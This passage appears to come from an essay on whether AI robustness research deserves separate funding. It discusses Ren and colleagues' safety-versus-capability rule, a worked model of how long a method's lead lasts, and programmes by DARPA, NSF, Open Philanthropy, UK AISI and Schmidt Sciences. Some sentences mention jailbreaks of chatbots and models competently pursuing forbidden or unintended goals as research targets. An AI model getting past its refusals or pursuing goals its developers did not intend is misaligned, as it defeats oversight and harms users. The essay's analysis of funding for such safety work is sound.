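If robustness is a separate target from capability, research on training methods deserves its own funding. The best argument for this is still the ten-point gain on ImageNet-R with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. But one good result isn't enough, since DeepAugment helped on ImageNet-R and hurt on French shop fronts. Researchers who can pick the test set after seeing the results will usually find one on which their method does well.

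A funder could reasonably ask applicants to:

- name several shifts in advance, and leave at least one untested until the method is finished
- report ordinary accuracy, effective robustness and relative robustness for each shift
- compare the method with an ordinary model that costs as much to train
- repeat the main test on a much larger model.

Asking for both robustness measures closes a loophole, because a method can raise effective robustness by lowering ordinary accuracy and can raise relative robustness just by raising ordinary accuracy.

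Ren and colleagues doubt that conventions such as keeping the model constant when comparing methods will hold up, because once a test becomes popular, there is strong pressure to raise scores by using a more capable model. They would rather have tests that control for capability by design. Funding conditions are stronger than conventions because a funder can withhold money, but they bind only its own grantees. It therefore makes sense for funders to pay for better tests as well as impose conditions.

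### A rule for moving research effort

Ren and colleagues also draw a general rule from the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that AI methods built to get the most out of a fixed amount of computing power eventually lose to methods that can use more of it. They conclude that safety researchers should work on flaws that will persist or appear in future models, and give less attention to flaws that scaling will probably fix.

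On this view, researchers should move to another problem when scores on a benchmark rise closely with capability, even if the benchmark measures something desirable and current models do badly on it. Ren and colleagues want developers to claim a safety improvement only when safety has improved more than capability has. They warn that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work in grant applications, so a funder can't rely on the label.

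A funder can quickly check whether a kind of robustness needs separate funding by seeing how closely its benchmark scores track the computing power used to train models. Across the chat models tested, computing power had a rank correlation of 86.1% with scores on the text benchmark ANLI, but between −9.2% and −22.5% with resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (attempts to get past a chatbot's refusals). By this test, new work on ANLI should get little money and work on jailbreaks should get more. However, the figures describe past models, and Ren and colleagues recommend checking them again as training techniques change.

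One objection is that a problem scale will solve later may do harm now. A clinic that screens patients with an unreliable classifier this year gains nothing from a better one in five years. This objection is good for a funder concerned with today's patients but weaker for one concerned mainly with future AI systems, whom Ren and colleagues address. It also supports funding practical help more than research. The clinic would probably gain more from testing the classifier locally before using it, or from training images from its own cameras, than from a method that takes three years to develop.

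Another objection is that robustness may rise with scale only because somebody developed the right method. In Jeon and colleagues' tests on real applications, for example, augmentation helped only pretrained networks. A funder who looked only at networks trained from scratch would have rejected a method that worked well with more data. Ren and colleagues partly accept this point. They say people should judge a new technique by how much it makes safety scores rise with scale, as well as by the immediate improvement. If a widely used technique makes robustness to attacks rise with capability, researchers can move on.

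That answer works for existing techniques, but it doesn't tell a funder which new ones to support before anyone has tried them at scale. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives a reason to start early, citing an estimate, based on several technologies, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Adding safety features later costs more and is sometimes impossible.

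### How long a method's lead lasts

An invented example shows how much depends on the speed of ordinary progress. Suppose that:

- a new method adds 10 points of accuracy under some shift
- scaling adds 2 points a year under the same shift
- the method fixes only mistakes that scaling would eventually fix, so the two gains don't add up.

The method's lead shrinks by 2 points a year and disappears after five years, averaging 5 points over that time. A service that classifies a million shifted pictures a year would make 250,000 fewer mistakes over the five years.

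Researchers often test methods on small models, and the gain may be smaller on the models that people actually use. If G is the original gain, s is the share that survives on larger models, and r is the yearly gain from scaling, then

years of lead = s · G / r

With G = 10, the lead lasts this long:

| Yearly gain from scaling | All of the gain survives | Half survives | A tenth survives |
|---|---|---|---|
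| 1 point | 10 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| 2 points | 5 years | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| 5 points | 2 years | 1 year | 10 weeks |

The total benefit falls faster than the lead. If half the gain survives, the lead is half as large and lasts half as long. For a lead that shrinks by 2 points a year, this reduces the total benefit from 25 point-years to 6.25.

Delay also reduces the method's value. If the method takes three years to develop, scaling will already have supplied 6 of the 10 points. The remaining 4-point lead shrinks to zero over the next two years, so it is worth 4 point-years. If scaling added 5 points a year, the method would be obsolete before it was finished.

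These results depend heavily on the assumption that the method's gains don't add to those from scaling. If the method fixes mistakes that scaling doesn't, a developer can apply it to every new model and stay 10 points ahead. Over ten years, that lead is worth 100 point-years. If only a quarter of the gain remained, it would still be worth 25 point-years, as much as the full gain in the original example. A funder should therefore ask which mistakes a method fixes as well as how many.

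A method could also change the rate of progress. Suppose it adds nothing at first but raises the yearly gain from 2 points to 3. After three years and four months, it would overtake the method with the 10-point head start, whose lead is shrinking. Anyone who tested the two methods on a single small model would have chosen the wrong one.

How long a robustness method stays ahead of scaling varies widely. On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment and AugMix kept about 90% of their gain when Hendrycks and colleagues moved from a ResNet-50 to a much larger ResNeXt-101. But CLIP overtook the augmented network by a wide margin the following year, so the lead lasted only months for anyone who could use CLIP. Scaling may not improve robustness to attacks computed against each new model, in which case a method's lead would last indefinitely. For most natural shifts, nobody knows how fast scaling closes the gap,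 because few teams rerun the same test on each year's models.

### What funders have paid for

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for defences against deliberate attack. Its 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, describes an arms race in which each defence stops particular attacks and new attacks soon get past it. DARPA wanted defences against whole classes of attack. It excluded robustness to general noise, reasoning that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. Most work on ImageNet-C would therefore not have qualified.

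DARPA scored each defence in two ways:

share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over an existing defence = (M − P) / (B − P)

By the end of its four-year programme, DARPA wanted defences for images to recover more than 95% of the accuracy lost to an attack and to help more than three times as much as existing defences. Suppose an attack cuts a system's accuracy from 80% to 10%, and that an existing defence would raise it to 30% and a new one to 50%. The new defence recovers 57% of the lost accuracy and helps twice as much as the old one. To meet both targets, it would have to raise accuracy under attack above 76.5%.

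Comparing against the unattacked system partly controls for capability, since an accurate but fragile system has more accuracy to recover. But neither formula includes the defended system's accuracy without an attack, so a defence could score well and still make the system worse in ordinary use. DARPA planned to consider errors and computing costs separately. It set no award sizes in advance. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

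The US National Science Foundation (NSF) took almost the opposite approach. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, planned to spend $20 million over two years. NSF counted robustness, resilience to rare events and safe generalization to unfamiliar domains as kinds of safety, but excluded defence against adversaries. NSF reasoned that tests on a fixed set of examples give little assurance about unprecedented conditions. Applicants had to state their assumptions about the system's environment and explain how they would check that the system was safe there.

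NSF also excluded projects that improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. Ren and colleagues proposed a similar rule the following year. But NSF didn't require proposals to include a measurement of capability, so reviewers had to judge from each project's aims. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards to 11 projects, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

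Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, applied similar reasoning to language models. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, none of them on image recognition under natural distribution shifts. The nearest equivalent to robustness is keeping a model within its developers' rules when inputs are hostile or unusual.

Open Philanthropy (2025) asks applicants for work on inputs that make a model competently pursue a forbidden goal. It is less interested in misunderstandings and honest mistakes, because it expects those to disappear as developers make models more capable. It also says new tests of competent rule-breaking should ideally measure any loss of general capability. That measurement would expose a method that makes a model safer only by making it less useful, but it wouldn't show whether a safety gain came from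 greater capability.

The British government has since committed money to research on some of the problems that Open Philanthropy expects to fade. In March 2026, it offered up to £40 million over six years for research on flaws such as hallucination and unpredictability. In *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology describes an effort to rethink AI tools "rather than simply scaling up existing systems". In June, the department announced in *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable* that laboratories led by Oxford and University College London would share up to £60 million. The government hopes the same research will produce new capabilities, so it isn't trying to separate reliability from capability.

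Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a separate fund for risks from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. AISI's *The Alignment Project* offered up to £1 million per project. In February 2026, the UK government said the fund totalled £27 million and announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. In October, the government promised AISI itself another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI tests powerful models before their release, and testing is useful whichever view of robustness is right.

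*2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, Oregon State University's listing of a call from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, says that one aim is to understand why models learn goals that fail under distribution shift, pressure or long interactions. This problem differs from losing accuracy on unfamiliar pictures, because a model can remain competent while pursuing the wrong goal.

NSF, DARPA and Open Philanthropy mean such different things by robustness that their funding choices can't settle the dispute about image classifiers. A researcher with a new method for natural shifts could have applied to NSF, but DARPA and Open Philanthropy were looking for work on other kinds of robustness.

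### Would companies pay for it anyway?

A company has good reason to fix failures that its customers notice. If the company would have developed the grant-funded method at the same time anyway, the grant only saved the company money. In the invented example, an 80% chance of this would reduce the grant's expected benefit from 25 point-years to 5.

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest choosing problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, which is how much progress extra resources would bring. In a table they call a rough sketch, they give robustness to attacks the top rating for importance, the lowest for neglectedness and a middle one for tractability. The ratings date from 2022 and don't cover natural shifts, so their general account of neglect is more useful here. They expect people to neglect problems that involve rare disasters or that harm society at large. By that reasoning, a company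 is more likely to fix errors on blurry photographs from paying customers than errors on household objects in countries where it sells little.

DARPA's GARD programme shows how hard it is to know what companies would have funded themselves. Its public page, *GARD*, lists IBM and Google Research among the contributors, and Intel was the prime contractor on a four-year, multimillion-dollar project with Georgia Tech. These companies could probably have paid for some of the research. But the programme also produced a public testbed, a toolbox of attacks and defences, and a dataset of physical attacks on object detectors. Companies have less reason to pay for tools that their competitors can use.

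The same argument applies to training data. Companies may well do excellent research on data, but outsiders learn little from it if the data and results stay private. Public money can pay for research whose data and results are published.

### Could robustness research speed up capability?

Some funders worry that more capable AI will bring serious risks, and don't want to hasten it by accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika share this worry. They argue that a safety method that also improves general capability may leave people no safer overall, because a more capable model can avoid more accidents but also do more damage. They advise researchers to measure a method's effect on both safety and capability, and to aim for a better balance between the two. More cautious researchers can look for methods that leave capability almost unchanged.

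Combining DeepAugment with AugMix easily passes this test, as does replacing some of CLIP's training photographs with renditions, because neither improved accuracy on ordinary photographs by much. Collecting a larger and more varied dataset usually fails it, because doing so tends to make the model more capable in general.

WiSE-FT, the weight-averaging method, is a harder case because it improved accuracy both under distribution shift and on ImageNet. Most users would want both gains, but a very cautious funder would prefer a method that improved only accuracy under shift. Refusing to fund WiSE-FT for that reason seems excessive, since its robustness gain was several times larger than its ImageNet gain, and a small gain on ImageNet is unlikely to hasten dangerous AI.

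Robustness could also speed up AI without changing capability scores such as ImageNet accuracy. Ren and colleagues cite the argument that self-driving cars remain rare because they aren't robust enough. If so, better robustness would let companies sell more of them and invest the proceeds in further development. Ren and colleagues include this argument among those that intuition can't settle, and nobody in this dispute has measured the effect.

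The concern that funding will advance capability is most serious for large projects on advanced models. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that capability research is far from neglected, which implies that a small academic grant adds little to it. The same point also weakens the case for spending that grant on capability research in the hope that robustness will follow.

### Who can afford which experiments

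Awards to the 11 projects in NSF's first round averaged about $990,000 each. NSF capped its smaller awards at $800,000 over three years and its larger ones at $1.5 million over four, and this money had to cover salaries as well as computing. Other funders offer somewhat more. Open Philanthropy expected most grants to fall between $50,000 and $5 million. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, a listing of the Schmidt Sciences call, lists one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more.

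Budgets of this size suit test sets, augmentation methods and small experiments on data, such as those by Fang and colleagues and by Feuer and colleagues. A university team would find it much harder to train many models on hundreds of millions of images, changing one thing at a time.

This affects what each view's supporters can prove. University researchers can show that a method or dataset helps a small model, but often can't measure how much of the gain remains on a large one. Companies can measure it, but they don't have to publish the results or release the training data.

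A funder can narrow this gap by providing computing power as well as money. The British government promised its new laboratories computing capacity worth tens of millions of pounds, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. A smaller funder could start with many cheap projects and hold back part of the budget to test the most promising methods on a large pretrained model. It would stop funding any method that lost most of its gain on the large model, even if the method had done well on a ResNet-50.
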